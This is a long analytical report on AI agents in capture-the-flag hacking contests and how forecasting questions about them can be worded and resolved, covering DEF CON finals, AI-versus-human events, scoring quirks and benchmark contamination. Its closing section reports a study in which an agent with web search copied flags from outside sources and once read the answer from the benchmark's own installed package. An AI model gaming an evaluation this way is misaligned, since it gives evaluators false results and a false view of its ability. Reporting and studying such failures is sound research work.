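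The Benevolent Bureau of Birds won a competitive bid for a fixed four-year term, according to the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2026), which has students and alumni in the group. If the group serves the full term, it will run the finals up to August 2029. A forecasting question that closes in 2030 or later would need to allow for rules set by organizers not yet chosen.

The change also removed the strongest competitor. The new organisers had won the previous four finals as Maple Mallard Magistrates, an alliance of PPP from Carnegie Mellon University, Maple Bacon from UBC, and The Duck from Theori, the company behind Xint. Theori is one of the firms best placed to build an AI entrant, but it would presumably face a conflict of interest if it entered, because some of its people are now organisers.

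Team names can also make a question ambiguous. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight* credits PPP with victories that the scoreboard lists under the alliance's name, so a resolver could reasonably answer either yes or no to "Did PPP win in 2025?"

### 2016: seven machines, then one against people

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the forerunner of the AI Cyber Challenge and was more like an attack-defence CTF than its successor. In its final, held the day before the 2016 human final, seven automated systems attacked one another and repaired their own software without human help. The machine final lasted about ten hours and 95 rounds.

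DARPA built an operating system, DECREE, for the contest. An ordinary system such as Linux gives programs hundreds of ways to request services, like opening a file or starting another program. DECREE had seven, enough to send and receive data, manage memory, get random numbers and stop. This made it practical for a machine to analyse everything a program could do, and it meant that none of the exploits would work on ordinary computers.

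In each round, a system's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the program still worked properly and at a reasonable speed. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system exploited.

A program that works perfectly earns 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 if nobody breaks into it and its owner attacks nobody. If the owner exploits three of the six rivals, it earns 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. A successful attack by one rival halves that to 1.5, and a patch that stops the program from working reduces it to 0, however many rivals the owner has exploited. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round, so a system could lose points by fixing a flaw that none of its rivals had found.

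Mayhem, built by the Carnegie Mellon spinoff ForAllSecure, won. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which input would send a program down a particular path, and it used no language model. *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, a news story from the time, reports that Mayhem pulled ahead in round 10 and kept a clear lead, even though system failures left it with no points in several later rounds. Keeping the machines running was one of the biggest difficulties, as it was for the AI Cyber Challenge finalists nine years later.

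Mayhem then joined the human final. To make this possible, Legitimate Business Syndicate ran that year's contest on DECREE as well, with scoring close to DARPA's, so the human teams had to play on a system designed for machines. Mayhem still finished 15th of 15. PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team with close ties to Mayhem's builders, came first.

Mayhem's last-place finish is weaker evidence about its hacking ability than it looks, because it reportedly had trouble using the contest's data feed for much of the game. That trouble may explain the result as much as poor hacking does. But the simplified operating system helped Mayhem a great deal, and it would probably have done worse on ordinary software. A question such as "Will a machine beat at least one human team?" would have resolved no in 2016, and nobody could have said with confidence how much of that was due to Mayhem's ability.

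In 2017 the organisers changed the format by inventing a processor with nine-bit bytes instead of the usual eight. This made most existing analysis tools useless, and Mayhem would have needed a major rebuild to play.

### 2025: an agent wins matches in the background

AI returned to the final in 2025, nine years after Mayhem, through LiveCTF. Blue Water, which came second overall, won the LiveCTF tournament with an autonomous agent running alongside its human player. SRLabs reports that the agent solved three of the five matches on its own. SRLabs inferred from the streams that the setup was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, and ran about ten agents in parallel, but Blue Water had published few details.

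In one match the player, Sampriti, was still working on the puzzle when a judge announced that Blue Water had won. The agent had submitted the flag without Sampriti noticing. Some competitors thought this came close to cheating, but the rules did not forbid it.

The agent probably affected the race for first place. Carnegie Mellon University says LiveCTF narrowed the Magistrates' lead going into the last day, although it doesn't mention Blue Water's agent. LiveCTF's puzzles were short and self-contained, the kind of work that suits an agent best. The result is weak evidence of whether the agent could have defended a set of services for three days while 11 other teams attacked them. OtterSec later described the 2025 contest as an "early warning shot" for what AI did to Jeopardy events the following year.

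### 2026: human-led AI and a new champion

In March, DEF CON's *Call for Hosts* (2026) page introduced the new organisers and described Sampriti's earlier match as an exciting novelty. For 2026, DEF CON wrote, "we expect that novelty to be the norm." DEF CON was predicting how teams would play and did not promise a place to an AI team.

The clearest evidence of a rule comes from the qualifier in May. CloudLabs UFSCar reports that its team declared its AI policy as "HumanLedAi", and that the rules allowed AI help if people led the effort. Teams had to pick a label, so there may have been others, perhaps including one for autonomous entrants. But on a plain reading, an AI team whose people only set up the agents would not have qualified for the human-led label. It isn't clear whether the same rule applied in August.

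"Human-led" can cover very different amounts of AI work, even within one team. In a challenge about internet traffic carried by pigeons, the Brazilian players received photographs of paper strips covered in hexadecimal digits and spent the night typing them out by hand. The strips showed most of a message from a web server, but not the eight-character code needed to log in as the administrator. There are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes.

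Henrique Marcomini, one of the players, realised that the message's checksum, a number computers use to detect transmission errors, also depended on the missing characters, so only codes that gave the right checksum could be correct. The method needed the exact time the server had sent the message, and two guesses were wrong. Another player asked an agent to work out the time from other packets. The agent's answer left 34,800 candidates, few enough to try.

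People had the main idea, but they didn't get the flag until an agent supplied the time. A count of "challenges solved by AI" could include or exclude this challenge. Agents did worse on another challenge, a radio recording. One found a tidy pattern of 32 tones that misled the team, and others then tried many ways of decoding it without success. The failure wasn't only the agents' fault, because the humans had also made a wrong assumption.

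Agents' ability to solve challenges alone at this level was changing quickly. In April, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) judged that AI could not autonomously solve most challenges at contests as hard as DEF CON's. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay published on 1 May by a former member of a top international team, agreed that AI still couldn't solve everything there. But it argued that this was little comfort, because finals are usually harder than their qualifiers, and if agents take over the qualifiers, fewer strong human players will reach the challenges that AI can't yet solve.

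The essay's writer had also used GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models Include Security describes, and thought its Pro version would probably solve very hard exploitation problems within a 48-hour contest. By mid-year OtterSec had reached a similar view, at least for challenges up to medium-hard. The April judgement was therefore a poor guide to August, though it had not been clearly refuted, because a model can solve hard practice problems and still fail on most of the challenges DEF CON's organisers invent.

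Blue Water won the August final with 578,103 points, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team. That was 27% more than second-placed 0x4b52, which scored 454,797. SuperDiceCodeLovers came third with 425,686. The challenges included a programming language made of bird emoji, an invented computer architecture, a battle between bots, and the defence of a web browser from 1994. Some of these would have been rare in language models' training data. But DEF CON finalists faced strange machines long before language models existed, so the organisers may not have chosen these challenges to be hard for AI.

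The university doesn't mention AI in its account. It highlights Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student who built and ran the software that handled rebates. Given what Blue Water did in 2025, the team probably still used agents, but the university had little reason to discuss agents when celebrating its students. No AI team appears to have qualified.

Blue Water's rise from second place to first also doesn't show that AI helped. Stevens had come second in each of the previous three finals, and the team that won them had left to run the contest, so Blue Water might well have won in 2026 without improving.

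### The other contests at DEF CON

DEF CON hosts many smaller contests at the same time, often in "villages" devoted to one subject, and headline writers easily confuse them with the main final.

In August 2026 the South Korean company AUTOCRYPT won the Car Hacking Village's capture the flag. AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that it had competed against 83 teams and was the first to solve every challenge, 25 hours into the 50-hour contest. It credited a combination of AI analysis technology and expert judgement, so by its own description the team was AI-assisted. The company sells security products, which gives it good reason to stress the AI. A headline could easily misreport this result as "AI wins DEF CON hacking contest".

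The AI Village's *HalCTF* announcement describes a contest only for machines, in which entrants build autonomous agents that attack the targets and collect the flags without human help. Any winner would be an AI, so if HalCTF went ahead as planned, "Will an AI win a CTF at DEF CON in 2026?" was bound to resolve yes, even if every agent was weak.

A third event encouraged the use of AI but did not require it. OWASP's rules, *The Fine Print*, describe AI tools as part of the intended way to find and patch flaws in six named programs. Two of the programs, Juice Shop and WebGoat, were made to teach security and have public solutions, so success with these two is weak evidence of new ability.

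DARPA also announced the winner of its separate AI Cyber Challenge at DEF CON. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025) is a DEF CON listing for a talk on how Claude had done in contests elsewhere. A careless search for "AI", "CTF" and "DEF CON" could turn up any of these.

### Three ways to word the question

| Wording | 2016 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI wins DEF CON CTF" | No; Mayhem came last | No, though an agent helped to win LiveCTF | No |
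| "An AI team qualifies" | Depends on whether Mayhem's special place counts | No | Apparently no |
| "The winning team used AI" | Depends on what counts as AI | Unclear; the runner-up did | Very probably yes, but not confirmed |

A forecast that "an AI wins DEF CON CTF" depends first on whether an AI may enter. In 2016 the organisers changed the whole game to let one in, and they haven't promised to do so again. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the organisers will admit autonomous entrants to a given final, a 50% chance that a serious developer will then take part, and a 60% chance that its system will win. The forecast is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 7.5%. If a much better model raises the chance of winning to 90%, the forecast rises only to about 11%. A forecaster could therefore give a low probability while believing that an AI would probably win if it entered.

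The forecast "An AI team qualifies" depends even more directly on the missing rule. The qualifier should be easier for an AI team than the final because it is online, uses the Jeopardy format and doesn't require teams to defend a service. An agent could conceivably finish in the top twelve of the qualifier years before it could win the final in Las Vegas. But if only human-led teams may enter, the organisers could refuse an AI team its place, or its builders could enter as a human-led team and say afterwards that the people had done nothing. The criterion has to cover both cases and specify whether an invitation like Mayhem's counts as qualifying.

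Forecasters can ask whether "the winning team used AI" without the contest reserving a place for machines, because human teams can already use agents. To resolve the question, the organisers would have to require the winner to disclose its AI use, or the resolver would have to rely on whatever the players choose to publish. If nearly every finalist uses agents, as DEF CON expected for 2026, the answer is also as predictable as it was for Pwn2Own.

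## Contests that enter AI teams against human teams

Since 2025, several contests have ranked AI teams and human teams on the same scoreboard, as the DEF CON final did once, with Mayhem in 2016. AI teams beat most of the human teams in some contests and finished near the bottom in others. Much of the difference came from which puzzles the organisers chose, how many they set and whom they let in.

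### AI vs Humans: one puzzle set the best rank

AI vs Humans was a 48-hour contest held in March 2025 by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and training. The AI entrants had to work autonomously. All 20 puzzles were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) explains that Palisade chose these types because an agent can solve them on its own computer, without interacting with a remote machine. Palisade also aimed for a difficulty at which one of its own agents would solve about half the puzzles.

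Palisade's results list seven agents. Four solved 19 puzzles, one solved 18 and two solved 14. The best of them, CAI, placed 20th.

CAI's rank depended heavily on which puzzles the organisers chose. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. No AI team solved the last one, so 20th was the best place left, and CAI took it because the faster team ranks higher when scores are equal. AI teams had been in the top 20 earlier in the contest. CAI might have finished well above 20th if the organisers had left out that one puzzle, because only speed would then have separated the leaders. Ten more puzzles like it might have left CAI 11 puzzles behind the best human teams instead of one.

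The low ceiling also hid differences between the agents. CAI's builders had spent about 500 hours on their system, while Palisade only gave Claude Code a prompt about solving such puzzles. Both agents solved 19 puzzles, and they finished one place apart.

### Four of seven, or five of eight

Hack The Box reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 puzzles, while Petrov and Volkov report that four of seven agents did. A question asking whether at least five AI teams would solve 19 puzzles would have resolved yes according to the organiser's page and no according to its partner's paper.

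An eighth team that Palisade left out probably explains this. Anthropic entered Claude and reports that it solved 19 puzzles, finishing 30th overall and fourth among eight AI teams. In Palisade's table, the agent in 30th place is called FCT, belongs to the only AI company that accepted an invitation, and is the third-best AI. If FCT was Anthropic's entry, which seems very likely, an AI team missing from the table finished ahead of it. That team must have placed between 22nd and 29th, because Palisade's agents held 20th and 21st, so it must also have solved 19 puzzles. Including it, five of eight AI teams solved 19. Petrov and Volkov don't explain why it is missing.

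The number of human teams is also uncertain. Hack The Box refers to "403 human teams", but 403 counts all registered teams, including the AI teams. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* repeats both this figure and the five-of-eight figure, so a resolver looking for a second source could have found one that only copied the first.

### How one rank becomes several percentages

Of the 403 registered teams, only 158 solved any puzzle. CAI placed 20th, which is in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved a puzzle. Petrov and Volkov give both figures, but their abstract mentions only the 5%.

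The choice of which teams to count matters more at events that are free and easy to join, because many teams register and then do nothing. A week after AI vs Humans, four agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 4,135 solved nothing. The table shows each rank as a percentage of all registered teams and of the teams that solved at least one challenge.

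| Agent and contest | Solved | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs Humans | 19 of 20 | 20th | Top 5.0% | Top 12.7% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 859th | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% |
| Palisade's React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 2 of 62 | 3,199th | Top 39.4% | Top 80.1% |
| Claude, PicoCTF | 32 of 41 | 297th | Top 2.8% | Top 4.5% |

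React&Plan solved two puzzles out of 62. Someone selling it could truthfully have said that it outperformed 60% of human teams.

CAI's result at Cyber Apocalypse would also have made a forecasting question hard to resolve. Petrov and Volkov describe it as a top-10% performance and write that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans". But CAI finished 859th of 8,129 teams, and the top 10% ended at 812th. The question "Will an AI agent finish in the top 10%?" would have resolved yes based on the paper's wording and no based on the leaderboard.

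The Decoder's headline, *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, is true of most human teams at AI vs Humans but not of the best 19. For forecasting, a raw rank given with the number of teams counted is much safer than a percentage, and the number of puzzles solved is safer still.

### Why the same agents did worse a week later

Cyber Apocalypse had a wider range of puzzles, and about two-thirds of them required interacting with a remote machine. Palisade hadn't designed its agents' software for that. Its Claude Code entry, which had come 21st the week before, solved 5 of 62 puzzles and came 2,496th. CAI solved 20, so the 500 hours of work probably helped at this event, although they had made no visible difference at the first one.

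The off-the-shelf coding agent was probably much the same in both cases, but a forecaster who saw only the first result would have thought it was close to the best human players, and one who saw only the second would have thought it could barely compete.

Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse data to estimate how hard a puzzle AI could solve. They measured how long human players took from first opening a puzzle to submitting its flag, and found that agents succeeded half the time on puzzles that took a median player about an hour. Idle teams affect this estimate less than they affect a percentile, but the measured times include any sleep or work on other puzzles, so the true working time may be shorter.

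### Claude's seven contests in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025, mostly without publicity. The results vary so widely that people could cite one of them to support almost any claim about AI and human hackers.

| Contest | Kind of contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate defence qualifier, February | Defending a network | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | Puzzles for high-school students | 297th of 10,460 |
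| AI vs Humans, March | Cryptography and reverse engineering | 30th of 161 |
| Western collegiate defence regional, March | Defending a network | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Very hard puzzles | Solved nothing |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Very hard puzzles | Solved nothing |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles for invited technology companies | 39th of about 180 |

Within about five weeks, Claude went from placing in the top 3% at PicoCTF to solving no puzzles at the DEF CON qualifier. It also solved none at PlaidCTF, like about 70% of the teams there.

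Anthropic's staff also gave Claude different amounts of help in different contests. During AI vs Humans, the researcher responsible left Claude to work alone. At PicoCTF, a researcher spent part of the contest typing the puzzles into a chat window and discussing them with Claude, which is closer to an AI-assisted team. Claude made slower progress that way than when it had its own tools.

The move also meant that the researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. The delay was about 1% of the 48-hour contest, but Anthropic calculates that without it Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th, because many teams had the same score and speed decided their order. Anthropic adds that Claude would have been the best AI team, but Palisade's table has AI agents in 20th and 21st place.

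Some failures had little to do with hacking skill. In the regional defence contest, one server played a text animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged on. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and after each automatic summary Claude lost the goal of logging on. Keane Lucas of Anthropic said a person would simply press Control+C (Axios, *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, 2025). An AI team's rank can depend on obstacles like this, which better software around the same model could remove.

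### NeuroGrid: "AI-only" or "AI-augmented"

Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, the NeuroGrid CTF, in November 2025. Over 72 hours, 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

In *Neurogrid CTF* (2025), 0ca, an entrant whose agent came fifth among the AI teams, calls the event an AI-only contest. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but launched the agents, watched for when they stopped and encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up. The organiser, Hack The Box, instead describes the same group of teams as "AI-augmented", with a human in the loop, in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (March 2026).

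0ca's entry counts as an AI team, though telling an agent not to give up is arguably help, and other entrants may have helped their agents more. The score of 32 therefore can't settle a question about what AI does alone. It also can't settle one about the best mix of people and AI, because the organiser didn't require people to contribute.

The report's main figure is a solve rate 3.2 times higher for AI teams than for human teams, across all active teams. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solve. Suppose a contest has two challenges. On the easy one, 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams succeed, a ratio of 2. On the hard one, 5% and 1% succeed, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.5, although the average AI team solves only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team (0.45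 against 0.21).

The report also gives a smaller figure for the AI teams' advantage, about 70%, which counts only teams that completed at least one challenge. Among those, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%. Some of the difference between the two figures comes from idle or struggling entrants, since 441 of the 958 human teams solved something, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. (The report gives the latter as 73.3%, but it is 72.5%.) Among the top 5% of each side, which is only about six AI teams, the average ratio falls to 1.69.

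Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams seem to have chosen which side to enter. Someone who builds an agent for a hacking contest probably knows more about hacking than the average newcomer, so part of the AI advantage may come from the builders' own skill. The result at the top is harder to attribute to self-selection, since one human team solved all 36 challenges while the 120 AI teams together solved only 33.

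### The 2026 benchmark that had no AI division

Hack The Box also runs the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026, and 33 of the top 100, had an account the organiser had designated for an AI agent.

The agents in this contest belonged to human teams rather than competing against them as separate AI teams. Across the whole event, agents submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. These figures probably understate AI's contribution, because a player could presumably run an agent and submit its flags from an ordinary account.

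The best teams had agents, but that doesn't show that the agents made them better, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. Hack The Box makes no causal claim. Half of all recorded solves came within 13.8 hours of the start in 2026, down from 26.1 hours in 2024, and the number of teams that completed everything rose from two to 15. Hack The Box is also cautious about this increase in speed. The challenges, the entrants and their tools all changed in those two years.

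Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* opens with the 2026 benchmark, but its headline refers to the 36 against 32 result from NeuroGrid in November 2025. The article distinguishes the two events, but someone who read only the headline and first paragraph could easily resolve "Will the best human team beat the best AI team at the 2026 benchmark?" as yes. The question should probably be annulled, because the 2026 benchmark had no separate AI ranking.

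### Codegate: an invited AI comes 18th

Codegate, a South Korean contest, invited an "AI hacker" to its final in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as a special guest and an autonomous agent that the university KAIST developed with the Codegate Security Forum. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that it finished 18th in the general division, which the Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won.

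The rules on CTFtime provide for 20 finalists in that division, 19 from the preliminary round plus the previous year's winner. Each team can have at most four people, all present in the hall. If the invited AI was added to those 20, it placed 18th of 21, rather than 18th of 20 as the rules alone would suggest. More importantly, the AI didn't have to qualify. 유's subheading uses a Korean word for reaching the final that could easily suggest that it qualified, so a question about whether an AI would "reach the Codegate final" could have resolved yes because of an invitation.

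The human players also had AI, although the organisers advertised the contest as a match between people and AI. According to the same subheading, strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. Eighteenth place is therefore evidence that one autonomous agent was worse than strong players who used AI, but it reveals little about how the agent would have done against people without AI. The agent was also one particular system, built by a university and a contest organiser, so its rank doesn't show the limit of what any AI could have done in July 2026.

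The name of a later South Korean event, the government's AI Hacking Defence Contest, is even more misleading for this purpose, because the finalists were AI-assisted teams. The contest drew 260 teams, of which 40 reached the final, and held its award ceremony on 2 December 2026. According to *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026), the finalists used four Korean AI models, and a hidden mission required them to design and build their own agents. The winner, Dropper, came from the security company AhnLab.

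### Up to 32 Claude agents against ten student teams

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams run a fictional company's computer network and must keep its services working and answer business requests while professional hackers attack. In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 Claude agents in the final against ten teams of eight students. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agents came seventh of the 11 teams with little help from Anthropic's employees.

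The Claude agents beat four of the ten student teams in the national final. Most or all of the student teams had won a regional contest to get there, but Anthropic had arranged for Claude to play. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), an account by one of the attackers, reports that 30 to 40 Claude agents had come fifth of nine in the Western regional a month earlier. Only the top two teams there could advance.

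Some later accounts omit the guest AI team. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts 10 teams in the final. A resolver who relied on the winner's page could conclude that no AI team had taken part, or could report seventh place out of the wrong number of teams.

The teams also faced different attackers. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (qweary, 2026), by the same attacker, reports that the organisers assigned two to four people to attack each team. Four attacked the student team that finished sixth, one place above the agents. The two who attacked the agents relied heavily on Claude Code. Both were veterans, and Claude Code kept working when they sometimes went out for food, so the agents didn't necessarily have an easier time. But a difference of one or two places in the ranking could reflect who the attackers were.

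Claude's results in the Western regional are among the few that can be compared between years. It came sixth of nine in 2025 and fifth of nine in 2026. In both years the organisers excused it from some physical equipment, such as cameras. In 2026, however, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of credit to use Claude, so the AI team was competing against people who had access to the same model. A rank only measures an AI team relative to its opponents, so the small change doesn't show that Claude barely improved. If opponents adopt the same technology, AI can improve a lot without the rank changing.

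### When the scoreboard is read, and whether targets fight back

Agents tend to solve the easier puzzles quickly and then make little progress. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. 김 (2026) reported in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* that the Codegate agent was seventh on the first afternoon. It later dropped to 18th. Both agents would have ranked much higher in a shorter contest with the same puzzles. Reports published during an event will also tend to overstate how well the AI does, so a forecasting question needs to specify the final scoreboard.

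Most of these contests used Jeopardy puzzles, in which nobody defends the target. CyberArena, a research project with no human entrants, shows how much easier that makes the task. Its researchers first gave 40 hacking tasks to agents working alone, and three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, solved the same 30. The researchers then used those 30 tasks in matches where each agent faced an opponent that could repair the flaws. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) reports that by the third round the three models captured only 52%, 37% and 35% of the flags.

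A model that solves every puzzle on a board may succeed half the time or less against an active defender. Some of that drop may come from the 20-minute rounds and from the use of AI agents as defenders, which can patch within minutes and are probably faster than humans. But the result is still a good reason not to use success at a Jeopardy event to predict an attack-defence final such as DEF CON's.

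### What the organisers sell, and what a live ranking is worth

Hack The Box makes money from the activity it is measuring, and its finding that AI is powerful but needs skilled people suits its business well. Its article on AI vs Humans ends by promoting its platform as a place to test AI agents. The article also lists web exploitation among the techniques the agents handled easily, although the contest had no web puzzles. The cover of the NeuroGrid report is addressed to security chiefs and reads "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025". The report recommends retraining staff, a service the company sells.

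The company's account may still be true. The company published numbers that weaken its own headline, including the narrower gap at the top and the three challenges that no AI team solved. The main risk for forecasters is choosing a misleading summary figure, which they can mostly avoid by using the counts of challenges solved.

Some organisers also have their own agents in the contest. Palisade set the difficulty of AI vs Humans and entered two agents, and the Codegate Security Forum helped to build the agent that played in its final. Neither result looks rigged, since Palisade's better agent finished behind an outsider's and Codegate's came 18th. But an organiser who knows its agent's strengths can still favour it unintentionally.

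Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep good systems out of a contest. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking AI, expecting them to want the publicity of beating some percentage of human players. None accepted, although one start-up that it hadn't invited did enter. The best AI rank in March 2025 was therefore the best among the systems entered, and stronger ones may have been absent. Entrants can also choose which results to publish. Anthropic disclosed both of its zero scores, which makes its account more believable, but a less open company could have entered without announcing it and published only its successes.

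Still, live contests have advantages over most laboratory tests. The puzzles are new to every entrant, and each entrant gets one attempt at a fixed time, so it can't rerun the model until it does well. Hundreds of people also work on the same tasks under the same time limit, so readers can compare an AI team's score with human scores, which they can't do with a benchmark percentage alone.

The single attempt is also a weakness, because an aquarium or a late start can change the result and nobody can repeat the contest to measure the effect. Laboratory tests can be repeated, as with the hardest simulated network used by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported its results in December 2026. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the network as that of a company producing sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew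 through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, completed the test in all 12 runs. These runs are much better evidence of reliability than one place on a scoreboard, and they tested a newer model than any of the contests above. However, they don't rank the model among human hackers, as many forecasting questions require.

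## Open capture-the-flag events that allow, restrict or ban AI agents

Most capture-the-flag contests have no separate ranking for AI teams. They are open online events, often run by students, where anybody can register under any name and the organisers decide whether players may use agents. In 2026 some organisers allowed agents without restriction, others banned them, and a few split the scoreboard in two, so a system that did well at one event could break the rules of the next.

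### BSidesSF: sixteen teams on the maximum score

BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, held its 48-hour Jeopardy-style contest from 20 to 22 March 2026. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists 688 teams. Sixteen of them, including first-placed Veria Labs, scored the maximum of 6,244 points.

Veria Labs used an agent system that it later released as open source. The system had several language models race to solve each of the 52 challenges, while a coordinator passed useful discoveries between them (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*). The company Include Security, whose staff also competed, reports that the small model GPT-5.4-mini quickly finished the easiest challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but reasoned most deeply.

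Only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but in 2026 every challenge had at least 25 solves. Include Security doesn't think the challenges were much easier in 2026. The company's writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that they would have placed about 75th in 2026 without AI.

Speed breaks ties, as at AI vs Humans. Suppose two teams run the same agent, which needs 20 minutes per challenge, and all 52 challenges are available from the start. A team that can afford 52 copies finishes in 20 minutes. A team with four copies works through 13 batches and finishes in four hours and 20 minutes. The first team ranks higher because it spent more, even though both have the same hacking ability. Teams also save time with software that detects new challenges and submits each flag as soon as an agent finds it. According to Include Security, the top ten teams had automated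 the whole process.

A team could get most of the points for little money. Include Security's writer ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan with a one-line prompt, occasionally steered it, and tried some challenges by hand. The company's team came 17th with 6,065 points, or 97% of the maximum. Skill still mattered, since hundreds of teams finished far behind, but the order of the top 16 depended on speed, and teams can pay to be faster.

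Veria Labs may not have been an AI team in the strict sense. Include Security reports that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything except a few puzzles that required finding facts in public sources. Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges, so either its system was better at those puzzles or people helped. A resolver would need to know which before accepting that "an AI came first".

### How CTFtime turns speed into rating points

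CTFtime also ranks teams across a whole year of events. CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year* lists the quantities it uses, and the published results fit this formula:

rating points = weight × (team's points / winner's points + 1 / team's place).

CTFtime assigns each event a weight, which was 25 for BSidesSF. Veria Labs, the winner, earned 25 × (1 + 1) = 50 rating points. The second team earned 25 × (1 + 1/2) = 37.5 and the 16th earned 26.6, although all three had full contest scores. Include Security, in 17th place with 97% of the full score, earned 25.8. The second team therefore got 12.5 fewer points than the winner for being slightly slower, while Include Security got less than a point fewer than the 16th team, despite its lower contest score.

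Only a team's ten best results count towards its yearly rating. A team with an automated system can enter contests every weekend and discard the poor results, so its year-end rank depends partly on how many events it can enter.

CTFtime appears to leave AI policy to the organisers. Neither its FAQ (*WTF is CTF?*) nor its listing conditions (*for organizers*) mentions AI. Its yearly ranking therefore combines events that allow AI agents with events that ban them.

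AI can still affect an event's weight, because players vote on it. In a March vote recorded by CTFtime (2026), one player gave an event 60 out of 100 and commented that all but three of its challenges were "sloppable", slang for solvable by AI without human thought. Most other votes were higher, and the event ended with a weight of 93.33.

### What can still change when the top score can't

CyLab Academy reports that the top 50 teams at the 2026 picoCTF, a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, also solved every challenge, so only completion time separated them.

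| Year | Points between 1st and 50th | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Teams finishing everything within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,150 | 71% | 0% |
| 2024 | 1,500 | 88% | 6% |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 81% | 0% |
| 2026 | 0 | 100% | 18% |

Even if much better models come out before a similar contest in 2027, the winner's share of the available points can't rise. A question about whether the winner will solve every challenge would resolve yes in both years, so it wouldn't measure the improvement.

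Other figures can still change. The average solve rate for hard challenges across the whole field rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18% in 2026. The median time before any team solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026. The solve rate is probably the better measure for a forecaster, because the median time can't fall much further and speed depends on spending. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because CyLab Academy couldn't see which tools players used, though it considers AI the most plausible main cause.

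### Why new challenges are a better test than old ones

After a contest, players publish write-ups of their solutions, and benchmark builders often reuse the challenges. A model tested on those challenges may then recall a published answer, and an agent with web access can look it up. DARPA avoided the recall problem by writing new flaws. At a live contest the write-ups don't exist yet, so a correct flag is much better evidence that the system solved the challenge.

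In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) paired three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two agent programs and entered the six resulting systems in five live contests in 2025. For comparison, they also ran the systems on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection dating from 2017 to 2023. Each system had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. On average, the systems solved 14.4% of the NYU CTF Bench challenges and 6.3% of the live contest challenges.

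These results are for models that were already old in 2026. BSidesSF also used new challenges, and newer models solved nearly all of them. The live percentages are also based on few successes. They are consistent with a total of 176 challenges, of which the best pair solved 17 and the three weakest solved nine each.

The clearest evidence against public benchmarks is a separate test in which Lee and colleagues gave one of the agent programs a web search tool. Its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, they found 63 cases where the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight where it used a published write-up. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own Python package and read the flag from it.

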